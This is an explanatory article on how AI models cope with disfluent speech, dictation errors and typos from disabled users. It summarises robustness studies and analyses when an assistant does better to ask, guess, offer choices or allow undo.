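An assistant might seem safer if it only deleted disfluencies, such as "um", repeated words and false starts. Transcripts of people who stutter may contain many of these. In *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones*, Teleki, Janjur and colleagues tested whether language models can remove disfluencies without losing anything else.

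They used hand-corrected transcripts of telephone conversations in which people had already marked every disfluency. The right answer was always the original text minus the marked words, so any other deletion was a mistake. The researchers measured two things:

- **Precision** is the share of the deleted words that the model was right to delete.
- **Recall** is the share of the disfluent words that it managed to delete.

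The GPT-4o models generally did well on both. Reasoning models, including o4-mini and the reasoning version of Phi-4, work through a problem at length before answering, and they tended to delete meaningful words as well. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family but showed the same tendency. Splitting long transcripts into pieces of about four sentences helped.

The tendency to over-delete is worrying because many assistants now reason before they reply. A reasoning model could turn "move it to Thursday, but not, not the morning" into "move it to Thursday" by treating the last few words as clutter. The evidence is indirect, though, because the models had to rewrite the text, and a model that drops a word when tidying a transcript may still take it into account when answering. The transcripts also came from ordinary telephone conversations, and Teleki and colleagues leave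 conditions such as aphasia and dysarthria to future work.

For systems that carry out spoken commands, Teleki and colleagues recommend models that delete too little over ones that delete too much, because leftover fillers do less harm than missing nouns and verbs. An assistant can usually go further and leave the text as it is, since it can understand "um, move it to, to Thursday" without a clean transcript.

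Fillers such as "um" can signal that a speaker is unsure, so "on, um, Thursday, I think" is a weaker instruction than "on Thursday". They are a less reliable clue when the speaker stutters or has difficulty finding words, because that person may hesitate just as much when certain.

### Where charity should stop

Sometimes the most charitable reading is that the person meant exactly what they wrote. Each of these invented messages contains something an assistant might try to correct.

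| Text received | Tempting change | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's letter says "recieve your results" | receive | The person is quoting someone else's mistake |
| Email Jon about Thursday | John | Jon is how he spells it |
| Why is apointment_date empty? | appointment_date | The program uses this spelling throughout |
| Tell her I'm sooorry | sorry | The extra letters add emphasis |
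| I might could do Thursday | I can do Thursday | In some dialects, "might could" means "might be able to" |
| Find me a blended Christmas dinner | a splendid Christmas dinner | The person can swallow only puréed food |

In the first few rows, the main danger is in rewriting. An assistant can understand that "recieve" means "receive" and still copy it exactly into a complaint to the clinic. In code, changing one letter can stop a program from working, so an assistant should leave a misspelled variable name alone unless it changes every use of the name.

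Names need more care because speech recognisers get them wrong most often. An assistant that never corrected them would leave "Siobhan" as "Chevron". *RECOVER* (2026) describes a method for correcting names and similar terms that looks up possible matches, allows only limited edits, and checks each edit with fixed rules and a second language model. An assistant with access to the user's contacts could similarly change "Chevron" to "Siobhan" if that is their physiotherapist's name, and leave "Jon" alone if there is a Jon in the list.

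Deliberate misspellings are hard to recognize without knowing the input method. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites "sooorry" as an intentional misspelling rich in emotion. That reading is nearly always right for keyboard input, but the extra letters may be accidental if the user has a switch device that sometimes repeats a letter.

An assistant can misread dialect. "I can't do no mornings" means that the speaker is unavailable in the mornings, but someone applying the rules of standard English too strictly might conclude that some mornings are fine. The assistant should understand the sentence as the speaker's own community would, and has no reason to change it. The same applies to the AAC user who wanted to keep his unusual grammar.

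The hardest requests to interpret are unusual ones that the user means as worded, because the assistant expects something more common. According to *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), an early version of ChatGPT gave a non-literal reading to 92% of implausible sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Assuming that the daughter received the candle is a good guess in ordinary conversation, but a bad one in a fairy tale where the candle is alive.

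Models may be more likely to misread implausible sentences while doing a second task. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested models on plausible and implausible sentences, with and without a second task. With the second task, the models often denied that an implausible sentence had its literal meaning, even though they had answered correctly without the task. An assistant in the middle of a long job might therefore misread an odd instruction as a more ordinary one, although the experiment did not test that.

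This problem may affect disabled people more than others, because some of what they ask for is rare in a model's training text. Most people would find "blended" an odd word to put before "Christmas dinner", but it is the most important word in the request if the user eats only puréed food. If that user asked last week how to thicken soup so that it is safe to swallow, the assistant should treat "blended" as more likely to be intended and look for recipes that work in a blender.

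## What happens to model performance when the input is altered

An assistant that is good at inferring what people mean should still answer correctly when a message is slightly damaged. Researchers test this by altering the wording of questions with known answers and counting how many more the model gets wrong.

Hu and colleagues ran a large experiment on altered input that compares speech with typing. Their software, HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), can alter a question in seventeen ways. Eleven imitate the effects of dictation, and six imitate slips on a standard keyboard.

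### How the HIVE experiment worked

Two of the dictation operators rewrite a question as someone might say it aloud, either in casual conversation or in a prepared talk. Three imitate a rewriting layer that shortens or tidies the casual version, and one only deletes its fillers. Each of the other five makes one kind of change to the written question, such as swapping words for homophones (words that sound the same).

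A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the spoken versions and two of the three rewrites. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the third rewrite, and fixed rules produced all the other changes. The experiment used no human speech or speech recogniser.

The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. Three benchmarks consist of arithmetic word problems, one of short programming tasks, and two of multiple-choice questions. In total, the models produced 550,000 scored answers.

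Each model also answered the unaltered version of every altered question it was given, so a lower score on the altered versions can't come from a harder set of questions. Some answers still change by chance. When the models answered the same unaltered questions twice, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong, so very small differences in the results mean little.

The models found some benchmarks much harder than others, so Hu and colleagues report relative changes. For each benchmark, they divide the accuracy on altered questions by the accuracy on the originals. They then combine the six ratios, r₁ to r₆, into a geometric mean:

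Relative change = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₆)^(1/6) − 1

A result of −7.4% means the models kept 92.6% of their original accuracy on average. A model that answered 60% of questions correctly with the original input would answer about 55.6% correctly with the altered input, a loss of 4.4 percentage points.

### What damaged the answers

The table shows the results for the dictation operators. The examples are invented variations on "Asha buys 3 bags of rice a week. Each bag weighs 2 kg. How much rice does she buy in 4 weeks?" The last column covers only the questions that a language model judged to have kept their meaning.

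| Change | Example | All questions | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual speech, compressed | How much rice does Asha buy in 4 weeks at 3 bags of 2 kg a week? | −24.1% | −14.9% |
| Casual speech, tidied in the same order | Asha buys 3 bags a week, and each weighs 2 kg. How much does she buy in 4 weeks? | −7.0% and −8.1% (two rewriters) | −5.5% and −6.4% |
| Casual speech, fillers deleted | So, Asha buys three bags a week, and each bag, it's two kilos, so how much… | −7.6% | −6.7% |
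| Casual speech | So, um, Asha buys, like, three bags a week, and each bag, it's, uh, two kilos, so how much… | −7.4% | −7.0% |
| Written question with fillers added | Asha, um, buys 3 bags of, you know, rice a week. | −4.4% | −4.3% |
| Prepared talk | So, Asha buys three bags of rice each week. Each bag weighs two kilos. | −4.1% | −3.7% |
| No capitals or punctuation | asha buys 3 bags of rice a week each bag weighs 2 kg | −2.7% | −2.7% |
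| Numbers as words | Asha buys three bags of rice a week. | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| Homophones | How much rice does she by in 4 weeks? | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| Missing function words | Asha buys 3 bags rice a week. | −0.2% | −0.2% |

Compression reduced performance by far the most, partly because only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning. The −14.9% figure is therefore the fairer measure of how well models handle compressed wording. For a person who dictates, −24.1% may be more relevant, because a tool that changes their question also gets them a wrong answer. A better rewriter than Qwen2.5-7B would probably change the meaning of fewer questions.

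Tidying the casual version without reordering it had almost no effect on accuracy, and deleting the fillers had almost none either. Adding fillers to a written question did lower accuracy, but they can't be the main reason that casual speech lowers it.

Keyboard slips lowered accuracy by 3.0% on average. Replacing a letter with a random one lowered it by 5.9%, and hitting a neighbouring key lowered it by 5.0%. The other four slips had smaller effects, from 2.8% for swapping two letters to 0.9% for missing a space. They may do less harm because they leave all the original letters in the text.

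The models' accuracy barely changed until about 12% of words contained a typing error. When every word contained one, accuracy on one arithmetic benchmark was 30 to 40 percentage points lower. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of 50%.

When the model had to construct an answer, as in arithmetic and code, its accuracy was 6 to 7 percentage points lower with spoken versions of the tasks than with versions containing keyboard errors. On multiple-choice questions, there was no clear difference. People rarely give an assistant a list of possible answers, so the arithmetic and code results are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

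Failure to recall memorized answers can't explain most of the loss from speech. The models may have seen some of the arithmetic problems during training, and unfamiliar wording could have stopped them recalling the answers. But the loss was almost as large on versions with new names and numbers, and about 79% as large on a set of newly written problems.

### Why the model solves the wrong problem

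Hu and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to lost tokens. A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, often a whole word or part of one. A misspelling can break a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, and a rewrite can remove it.

In one study, compressing questions left only 52.1% of their original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points. Swapping in homophones left 99.0% of the tokens and dropping function words left 94.2%, and accuracy barely fell in either case. Across all the alterations, the share of surviving tokens had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy. The number of new tokens was a much weaker predictor of that change.

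This is good evidence that replacing the original wording is riskier than adding to it, but it doesn't prove that token loss is the cause. An operator that removes many tokens also changes the order of the facts and how the sentences fit together. Two alterations lowered accuracy even though they kept nearly all the tokens. Adding fillers kept 94.7% of them and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Moving the question in front of the facts, which Hu and colleagues included as a control, kept 95.7% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

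The mistakes themselves are more informative. The researchers read 20 arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B had solved in writing but got wrong in casual speech:

| What went wrong | Problems |
|---|---|
| The model misapplied or dropped a fact | 11 |
| It lost track of the final question | 5 |
| The rewrite had changed the meaning | 3 |
| Its reasoning went off course | 1 |
| It made an arithmetic mistake | 0 |

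In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks. Two DVDs have been played 356 and 135 times, and the question is how many plays remain. Given the written version, the model applied the limit to each disc and correctly answered (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. The spoken version stated the limit in the middle of a long run of clauses. The model made no arithmetic error, but it applied a single limit to both discs together and answered 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

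The casual versions averaged 0.8 full stops and 18.3 commas, compared with 2.4 and 2.2 in the written originals. Missing punctuation can't fully explain the worse performance, because removing all of it from the written questions did little harm. Each fact in the written version has its own sentence, which the wording makes clear even without full stops, whereas the facts in the spoken version run together.

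A request to an assistant can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone dictates, "So I've got physio Tuesday and the dentist Thursday and I can't do mornings that day so can you move it." The assistant might understand every word and still move the wrong appointment.

Hu and colleagues advise people to state each fact separately and put the question at the end. This is sensible for someone who can plan a sentence before speaking, but much less useful to a person with aphasia or a severe stutter, who may have little control over where a sentence breaks.

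### Reasoning and newer models

Hu and colleagues also tested whether extended reasoning reduces the drop in performance, by running Qwen3-8B with and without it on 164 arithmetic problems. The table shows how many percentage points performance fell with each change to the input.

| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter replaced | 7.3 | No measurable loss |
| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
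| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed speech | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Reasoning recovered most of the performance lost to keyboard slips but hardly helped with speech. These results come from one model on one benchmark, where one percentage point is fewer than two problems, so only large differences are worth interpreting.

Hu and colleagues say that reasoning repairs alterations that leave the original tokens in place, but their own result for random letters does not fit this. Random letters break up a word's tokens, yet they did no measurable harm once the model could reason. A simpler explanation is that a misspelled word still contains most of the information needed to recover it, while a compressed question may have lost a fact that reasoning cannot restore. The researchers also tried light extra training, which did not fix the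 problem either.

Other researchers found that reasoning had the opposite effect on how well models handle typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by an average of 14.7 percentage points in its reasoning mode, more than for any other leading model or setting in the comparison. This test was also small, with 100 questions per task. Because the two results conflict, nobody should assume a reasoning assistant will cope with typing errors.

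More capable models aren't necessarily more robust. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the scores of even the largest models it tested by several percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models did. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, lost the most despite high accuracy on clean questions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that errors within Korean characters lowered the scores of two large models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

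GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these studies of altered text. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which are stronger, so it is unclear how much of this loss in performance remains. Hu and colleagues warn against using HIVE's figures as estimates for a leading assistant.

### What HIVE suggests for each technology

**Switch access.** HIVE suggests that switch users lose little by leaving out articles, capitals and full stops. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) supports this. It tested how well 41 open models identified the type of request in commands to a voice assistant. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, removing capitals made no measurable difference and removing punctuation made almost none. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

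But HIVE removed only every second function word from a full question. "Physio tue to thu not am" leaves out far more, including the verb. It is closer in length to HIVE's compressed questions, on which performance was poor. The comparison isn't exact, because a switch user chooses which words to keep, while the compressed questions came from a model that sometimes changed the facts. HIVE can't show whether the function-word result or the compressed-question result better predicts performance on real switch messages.

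Eye-gaze typing errors resemble HIVE's neighbouring-key slips, but may be much more common. In Cai and colleagues' simulation of inaccurate eye-gaze typing, about 13% of characters were wrong. If such errors fall at random, about half of all five-letter words will contain at least one, well above the level at which accuracy started to fall in HIVE.

**Dictation.** Light tidying did not help the models, and compression made their performance much worse. A feature that shortens long speech, such as Gboard's Rambler, may therefore make a message easier for people to read but harder for an assistant to answer correctly. None of the studies here tested Rambler, and a commercial rewriter may well preserve meaning better than Qwen2.5-7B did.

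The good result for homophones is only partly reassuring, because HIVE swapped at most three words per question and never changed number words, such as "two" to "to". It also didn't test removing negations, which would have changed the right answer.

A few uncorrected typing errors by a blind person using a screen reader should usually do little harm. However, none of HIVE's six keyboard operators drops a letter, so it did not test errors like "apointment". Its keyboard errors also produced non-words and left numbers unchanged. A slip that produces a different real word or a wrong date could do much more harm.

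HIVE's questions were all in English, and each was asked with no earlier conversation. No disabled people took part. The models also had no chance to ask what the person meant, which would be the obvious thing to do when a request is unclear.

### Recognition errors in questions and code

Studies that use a real speech recogniser can capture errors that HIVE leaves out. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) had a synthetic voice read out 1,500 Korean questions, added background noise and transcribed the audio with Whisper. Four language models then answered each transcribed question using a written passage that contained the answer.

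With faint noise, the models kept about 99% of their score on the correct text. With the loudest noise, when Whisper got about half of the characters wrong, they kept about 67%. The proportion was similar for all four models, although some were much better at answering questions in general. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, so the leading assistants might do better.

A single wrong character could change the question, as when "the Qing dynasty" became "the first dynasty". Across 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact answer 53% of the time, compared with 73% for the full set of questions with correct text. The two groups contain different mixes of questions, so the error may not explain the whole gap.

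Jung and Choi also tried telling the models that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors. This made almost no difference to the two largest models and made the other two worse. Telling an assistant "I'm dictating" may therefore help less than users would hope. The warning was very general, though, and telling a model which errors to expect, such as lost negations or wrong names, might work better. Jung and Choi did not test this.

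Technical terms cause similar problems. In *Lost in Transcription*, Havare, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used synthetic speech to ask questions about computer code. Speech recognition transcribed the function name "realloc()" as "real lock open close parentheses". A search system put the right piece of code in its top five results for 92% of the original English questions and 87% of the transcripts. When GPT-4o-mini corrected the transcripts first, the transcript figure rose to 90%.

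Havare and colleagues saw this improvement after telling their model to restore misheard code terms. Rewriting did not help in HIVE, where the rewriters mostly shortened and tidied sentences whose words were already right. A correction step is more useful when it targets a known kind of error. Even so, correction raised the word error rate from 46% to 56.6% on one set of Tamil questions about Python code.

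The type of task matters, as it did in HIVE. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that accept Persian audio, found that transcription errors steadily lowered performance on tasks that depend on the exact words, such as translation, but had little effect on multiple-choice reasoning. A test that uses only multiple-choice questions could therefore make an assistant look much more tolerant of dictation errors than it is.

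### Models that take audio directly

A model that receives the audio itself might avoid some of these errors, because it doesn't rely on a transcript that may be wrong. Jung and Choi compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts audio, with a text model of the same family and size that read Whisper's transcripts. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped with the correct one. On clean speech, the audio model scored 0.850 and the text model scored 0.813. The gap was wider in the loudest noise, where they scored 0.630 and 0.518.

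Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, found a similar advantage for audio models on spoken commands. In one example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the text model produced a command to deactivate feet. The audio model correctly produced a command to lower the heating. On a collection of home-assistant commands, the larger audio model identified the right kind of request 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the larger transcript-based system.

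The audio models' advantage was less consistent for details such as names and times. One correctly recognized a request for music but chose rock when the person had asked for rap. Whisper had transcribed "rap" correctly, so the transcript-based system got it right. This kind of error is also hard for the user to catch because there may be no transcript to check.

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after comparing four audio models with systems that passed Whisper's transcripts to a text model. Some of these systems used the same language model as the audio model they were compared with. The transcript-based systems matched or beat all three open audio models on tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story. Their scores also dropped less when background voices were as loud as the speaker. They lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points,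 while the audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the three tasks.

Billa also looked inside two of the audio models and found that they build something like a transcript. Removing this text-like information reduced their accuracy almost to zero. An audio model that forms its own transcript can misrecognise a word much as a separate recogniser can. In one question, both an audio model and its transcript-based equivalent turned "a mountie" into "Amante" and gave the same wrong answer.

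Much of the disagreement between the three studies probably arises because each set different tasks and Billa tested audio models outside the one family that the other two used. A few keywords are often enough to identify a news topic, so a damaged transcript does less harm there than in a command. The case for giving a model the audio directly is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is weaker still for disabled speakers. All three studies tested background noise, which affects the recording but not the way a person speaks, and audio models had no advantage in Alsayegh and Masood's tests of severe dysarthria.

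### Repetitions, pauses and corrections

*VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 audio models on speech with disfluencies. It used a synthetic voice to add repetitions, fillers, pauses, corrections and other interruptions to 2,300 general-knowledge questions, and it also tested background noise. A score of 1 means a model did as well as it had on fluent speech.

The audio models averaged 0.82, compared with 0.95 for Whisper followed by GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also report a human score of 0.97, but this isn't a fair comparison because the human listeners judged only whether they could understand the recordings and did not have to answer the questions.

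Scores also varied widely around the average. GPT-4o's audio version scored just 0.20 with white noise, but did slightly better than the transcript-based system on average across the other eight conditions. Many of the weakest results came from much smaller models.

Repeated sounds caused more trouble than repeated words:

| What was repeated | Average score of the audio models |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 0.95 |
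| The first sound of a word | 0.72 |
| Any sound in a word | 0.65 |

This is worrying for people who stutter, who often repeat sounds. Transcription did not solve the problem either, as Whisper and GPT-4o together scored only 0.58 with the most severe sound repetitions. Synthetic repetition may differ from real stuttering, so the results show a weakness but don't measure how much it affects any particular group.

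*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice assistants on real recordings of 100 requests, spoken by twelve people with natural hesitations and corrections. The assistants had to carry out the requests with tools, such as a function that searches for flights. A request counted as a success only if the assistant used exactly the right tools with all the right details.

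| System | All requests | Requests with a pause | Requests with a self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime (audio) | 60% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 (audio) | 54% | 50% | 35% |
| Whisper, then GPT-4o | 45% | 44% | 18% |

In one request, the speaker changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 started searching for flights to Rome more than two seconds before the speaker had finished. The transcript-based system also chose Rome, because Whisper had finalised the first part of the transcript before the correction arrived. Only GPT-Realtime completed the whole request correctly.

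The 18% for self-corrections is very different from the 0.99 that Whisper and GPT-4o scored on corrected questions in *VocalBench-DF*. The tasks differ, but timing probably explains much of the gap. In *VocalBench-DF*, the system received the whole recording before answering, while in the live test it could act on the first half of a sentence. This is encouraging for people who dictate a complete message before sending it, since the assistant will usually receive both the mistake and the correction. Acting too early is a bigger problem for people who rely on hands-free conversation and pause often.

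Lin and colleagues don't report recruiting anyone with a speech disability, and only 21 of the requests included a self-correction. The recordings are more realistic than synthetic speech, but the speakers were acting out assigned scenarios.

Newer results on the same recordings, from a different group than the one behind HIVE, are only slightly better. In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-Realtime completed 61% of the requests and Gemini-3.5 Flash 65%. Gemini-3.5 Flash, which had the advantage of receiving each request as a complete turn, scored 97% for choosing the right tools but only 72.5% for filling in details such as the destination or the date.

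## When to ask, when to guess and when to act

When an assistant is unsure about a date or a missing "not", it can ask the person what they meant, or it can choose the most likely reading and carry on. Asking seems like the careful choice, but a switch user may need several minutes to type the answer. A simple rule compares the two:

Ask when p × C(wrong) > C(ask)

- **p** is the probability that the assistant's best reading is wrong, which it can estimate from the prior and the input channel.
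- **C(wrong)** is the full cost of acting on a wrong reading. It includes the effort of correcting the mistake and any harm done before someone notices it.
- **C(ask)** is the cost to the person of reading the question and answering it.

The rule assumes the answer will settle the matter, which isn't always true for people who dictate. If the software turned "can't" into "can" in the request, it may do the same in the reply. The benefit of asking is then only (p − p′) × C(wrong), where p′ is the probability that the assistant will still be wrong after the answer.

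Assistive technology can make it harder to answer an assistant's questions and to notice and fix its mistakes. Answering and correcting both take a switch user a lot of effort, because both require typing. A blind person who types quickly can answer a question easily, but may take much longer than a sighted person to notice that the assistant did the wrong thing. For someone with severe dysarthria, even a short spoken answer may take several attempts.

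### A worked example

Suppose a switch user writes "physio tue to thu not am", and the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that its best reading is wrong. It could respond in three ways:

- It could ask an open question, such as "What would you like me to do?" The person replies, "one visit only, moved from tuesday to thursday", which is eight words.
- It could guess. If the guess is wrong, the person writes a ten-word correction, such as "no just one visit, move it from tuesday to thursday".
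- It could offer numbered choices. The person selects a number and then selects "send".

The example uses the average of 1.7 words a minute that Waller and colleagues give for switch scanning. If a word is five characters long, including the space, each selection takes about seven seconds. The example includes only the time the person spends writing, and assumes that they notice any mistake and that the right reading is among the choices.

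| Approach | What the person writes | At 1.7 words a minute | At 40 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 8 words | 4.7 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Guess with a 20% chance of error | 10 words, if the guess is wrong | 1.2 minutes on average | 3 seconds on average |
| Numbered choice | 2 selections | 14 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

For the switch user, guessing takes less time on average than asking an open question, and offering a numbered choice takes less time than either. The time for guessing varies a lot, since four times out of five the person writes nothing and the fifth time they spend almost six minutes on a correction.

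The order is the same for the typist because typing speed affects all three rows equally. Speed starts to matter once the example includes time not spent typing. If reading the choices takes ten seconds, the numbered choice takes the switch user 24 seconds, still much less than guessing. It takes the typist about 11 seconds, compared with three for guessing. The assistant should therefore offer choices to the switch user and guess for the typist, at least when a mistake does no other harm.

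Suppose a wrong guess also means a five-minute phone call to the clinic. The typist then loses about a minute on average when the assistant guesses, so even an open question is worthwhile. The switch user loses 2.2 minutes on average, which is still less than the 4.7 minutes needed to answer an open question. For the switch user, the harm from a wrong guess would have to equal about 18 minutes of lost time before an open question became the better choice. An assistant that asks everyone the same open questions will therefore serve some people badly, even if it judges the ambiguity correctly.

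These results depend on how much the person has to write. Many switch users would answer with "thu only", which takes 71 seconds, about the same as the average time for guessing in the table. If they could also correct a wrong guess in two words, guessing would take only 14 seconds on average, the same as the numbered choice.

The choices also have to include the right reading. If it is missing one time in ten and the person then has to write ten words, the average time rises from 14 to about 50 seconds. That is still better than guessing, but the advantage disappears if the right reading is missing more than about 16% of the time.

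### Ways to avoid an open question

An assistant has several options besides guessing silently and asking an open question. The replies below are invented responses to "physio tue to thu not am".

| Move | Example reply | What the person does if the assistant is right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and state the assumption | Assuming you want to move Tuesday's visit, the clinic has Thursday at 2 or 4. | Nothing extra | The person may miss the assumption |
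| Answer both readings | To move Tuesday's visit: Thursday at 2 or 4. To book all three days: 3 pm each day. | Nothing extra | The reply is longer |
| Offer short choices | 1. Move Tuesday's visit to Thursday. 2. Book all three days. 3. Neither. | Selects a number and sends it | The right reading may be missing |
| Act and allow undo | I moved Tuesday's visit to Thursday at 2 in your calendar. Reply U to undo. | Nothing | The person may not notice the mistake in time |
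| Confirm before acting | Ready to email the clinic and ask for Thursday afternoon. Reply Y to send. | Selects Y and sends it | The person may approve without reading |

**Stating the assumption** takes the least effort from the person, who has to reply only if it is wrong. It works well when the assistant is only giving information. The recipe assistant from earlier, which receives "I can eat nuts", could begin its reply with "This recipe contains walnuts because you said you can eat nuts." If it puts that sentence at the end of a long recipe, someone listening with a screen reader may stop before reaching it. A direct question about allergies would be safer here, because a wrong assumption could lead to an allergic reaction.

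Answering both readings of an ambiguous request makes sense when each answer is short. An extra 60 words take 18 seconds to hear at 200 words a minute. A switch user who would otherwise need 14 seconds to make two selections may still prefer to listen, because listening takes no physical effort. A fast typist using a screen reader could probably answer a clarifying question in less time.

An assistant can also put each choice on its own line and keep it short enough to hear in a few seconds. In the formative study for AskEase, the assistant for screen reader users described earlier, Chen and colleagues received a suggestion to list one actionable item per line. This layout lets people skim the list quickly or check a line character by character.

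People make the same kinds of mistakes when selecting a choice as when selecting a letter. A late switch press picks the next item, so the item after the likely answer should be a harmless one such as "Neither", not "Cancel the appointment". The keys for 1 and 2 are next to each other on most keyboards, so they are a poor pair of options for someone whose eye tracker is slightly off. Large, widely spaced buttons would help, but the application has to provide them.

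Dictation errors are less of a problem when choices are numbered. A speech recogniser might turn "two" into "to", but an assistant that has just offered three numbered choices can easily work out which one the person meant.

### Making undo work

Reversible actions are attractive because they require nothing more from the person when the assistant guesses correctly. However, the undo has to be practical for that person. Some applications show an undo button for only a few seconds. Even in 30 seconds, the switch user in the worked example can make only four selections, while a typist could write 20 words. Chen and colleagues note that screen reader users can miss changes on the screen and have trouble recovering when the focus moves unexpectedly, so a blind person might never find the button.

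Undo would work better if it had no time limit, or if the assistant accepted "undo" in any later message. When an action can't be reversed, the assistant can sometimes delay it. If it holds an email for ten minutes, a switch user has time to write a ten-word correction. Some messages are urgent, so the person also needs a quick way to skip the delay.

The assistant also has to know which actions are really reversible. Moving an appointment in a private calendar is easy to undo, but if the calendar notifies everyone invited, the same change may cancel a meeting or release a clinic slot that someone else then takes.

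Assistants can also let people intervene by showing them a plan. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in ChatGPT in March 2026, can present a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. A fast typist can read the plan and type "not that folder" in a few seconds, but a switch user would need almost two minutes to type the same words, and the assistant might finish the wrong job in the meantime. It would help if the user could pause the work with a single selection before writing the correction.

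### Constructed examples

Someone dictates, "Please move my physio appointment from Tuesday to Thursday and tell them I can't do mornings," but the software writes "can" instead of "can't". The assistant sees that the person's last six appointments were all in the afternoon, so it suspects an error. It replies, "Before I email the clinic, should I ask for a morning or an afternoon?" The person says "afternoon", and the assistant sends the email.

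When an assistant asks a dictation user to clarify something, the possible answers should sound different from each other. "Did you say can or can't?" is a poor question because the answer depends on the same small sound that the software has just missed. "Morning" and "afternoon" are much harder to confuse. Choosing distinct answers matters even more for someone with dysarthria, and an assistant that knows which words a person's recogniser often gets wrong should avoid questions that need those words as answers.

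A blind person using a screen reader types "delete the draft after the one to Priya". Their email program lists the newest drafts first, but the assistant receives them oldest first, so "after" could mean either of two drafts. The assistant moves one to the bin and replies, "I moved the draft called March invoice to the bin. Reply undo to restore it." The person writes "undo, I meant holiday dates", and the assistant restores the invoice and moves the other draft to the bin.

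The reply gives the draft's name immediately, so the person can catch the mistake without going back through the list. If the reply had been only "Done", they wouldn't have known which draft the assistant had deleted. If the program deleted drafts permanently, the assistant should have asked "March invoice or Holiday dates?" before acting.

A switch user writes "physio tue to thu not am", and the assistant finds no physiotherapy appointment in their calendar. It offers three choices: (1) email the clinic to move Tuesday's visit to Thursday afternoon, (2) email the clinic to book Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday afternoons, or (3) neither. The user selects 1, and the assistant sends the email.

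Each choice describes the whole action, including the email, so the person can clarify the request and approve the email with one selection. Asking which reading was right and then asking for permission to send would have required two.

If the calendar showed a single physiotherapy visit on Tuesday, the assistant might be 97% sure the person wanted to move it. Each guess would then lead to an average of about 11 seconds of corrections, slightly less than the 14 seconds the person would need to choose a number. The assistant could reasonably go ahead with anything it can undo, such as looking up free slots or preparing a draft.

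### Confirming actions that can't be undone

A payment, a permanent deletion or an email to a clinic can do harm that can't be fully undone, so the rule favours confirming such actions even when the assistant is fairly sure what the person wants.

A confirmation is useful only if it helps the person notice a mistake. If dictation turns "can't" into "can", the confirmation "Tell them you can do mornings?" repeats the wrong word, and listeners often miss that kind of error. "Tell the clinic that mornings suit you?" rephrases the message, so noticing the error no longer depends on hearing a single sound. This should make the error easier to catch, though it needs testing with blind listeners.

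If the person asks the assistant to write to someone else, they also need to hear the exact text before it goes out. The assistant can briefly summarize what the message will do, then give the full text. For a two-sentence email, that adds only a few seconds of listening.

The main objection to confirmation is that it wears people down. Confirming 20 requests a day, with two selections each, would take a switch user 4.7 minutes, compared with 12 seconds for someone who types 40 words a minute. People may also stop reading the confirmations. Someone who has approved 19 correct drafts has little reason to check the twentieth carefully, and might miss a wrong date in it.

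This is a good argument against confirming everything, but not against confirming the actions that matter most. If only three of the 20 requests are irreversible and the assistant confirms only those, the switch user spends about 42 seconds a day on confirmations. The user is also more likely to read confirmation requests carefully if they are rare. The assistant should therefore ask when the stakes are high, not just because a message contains misspellings or comes from someone who uses assistive technology.

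People will disagree about what counts as high stakes. One person may want to approve every email, while another may accept an occasional embarrassing mistake to save effort. Letting people set their own rule once would help. A switch user needs about four minutes to write "only ask before sending, paying or deleting". If each confirmation takes 14 seconds, avoiding 18 of them makes up that time.

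An assistant should check a standing instruction carefully before saving it, particularly if the person dictated it. If dictation software turns "don't send anything without asking" into "do send anything without asking", the error could affect every later request.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

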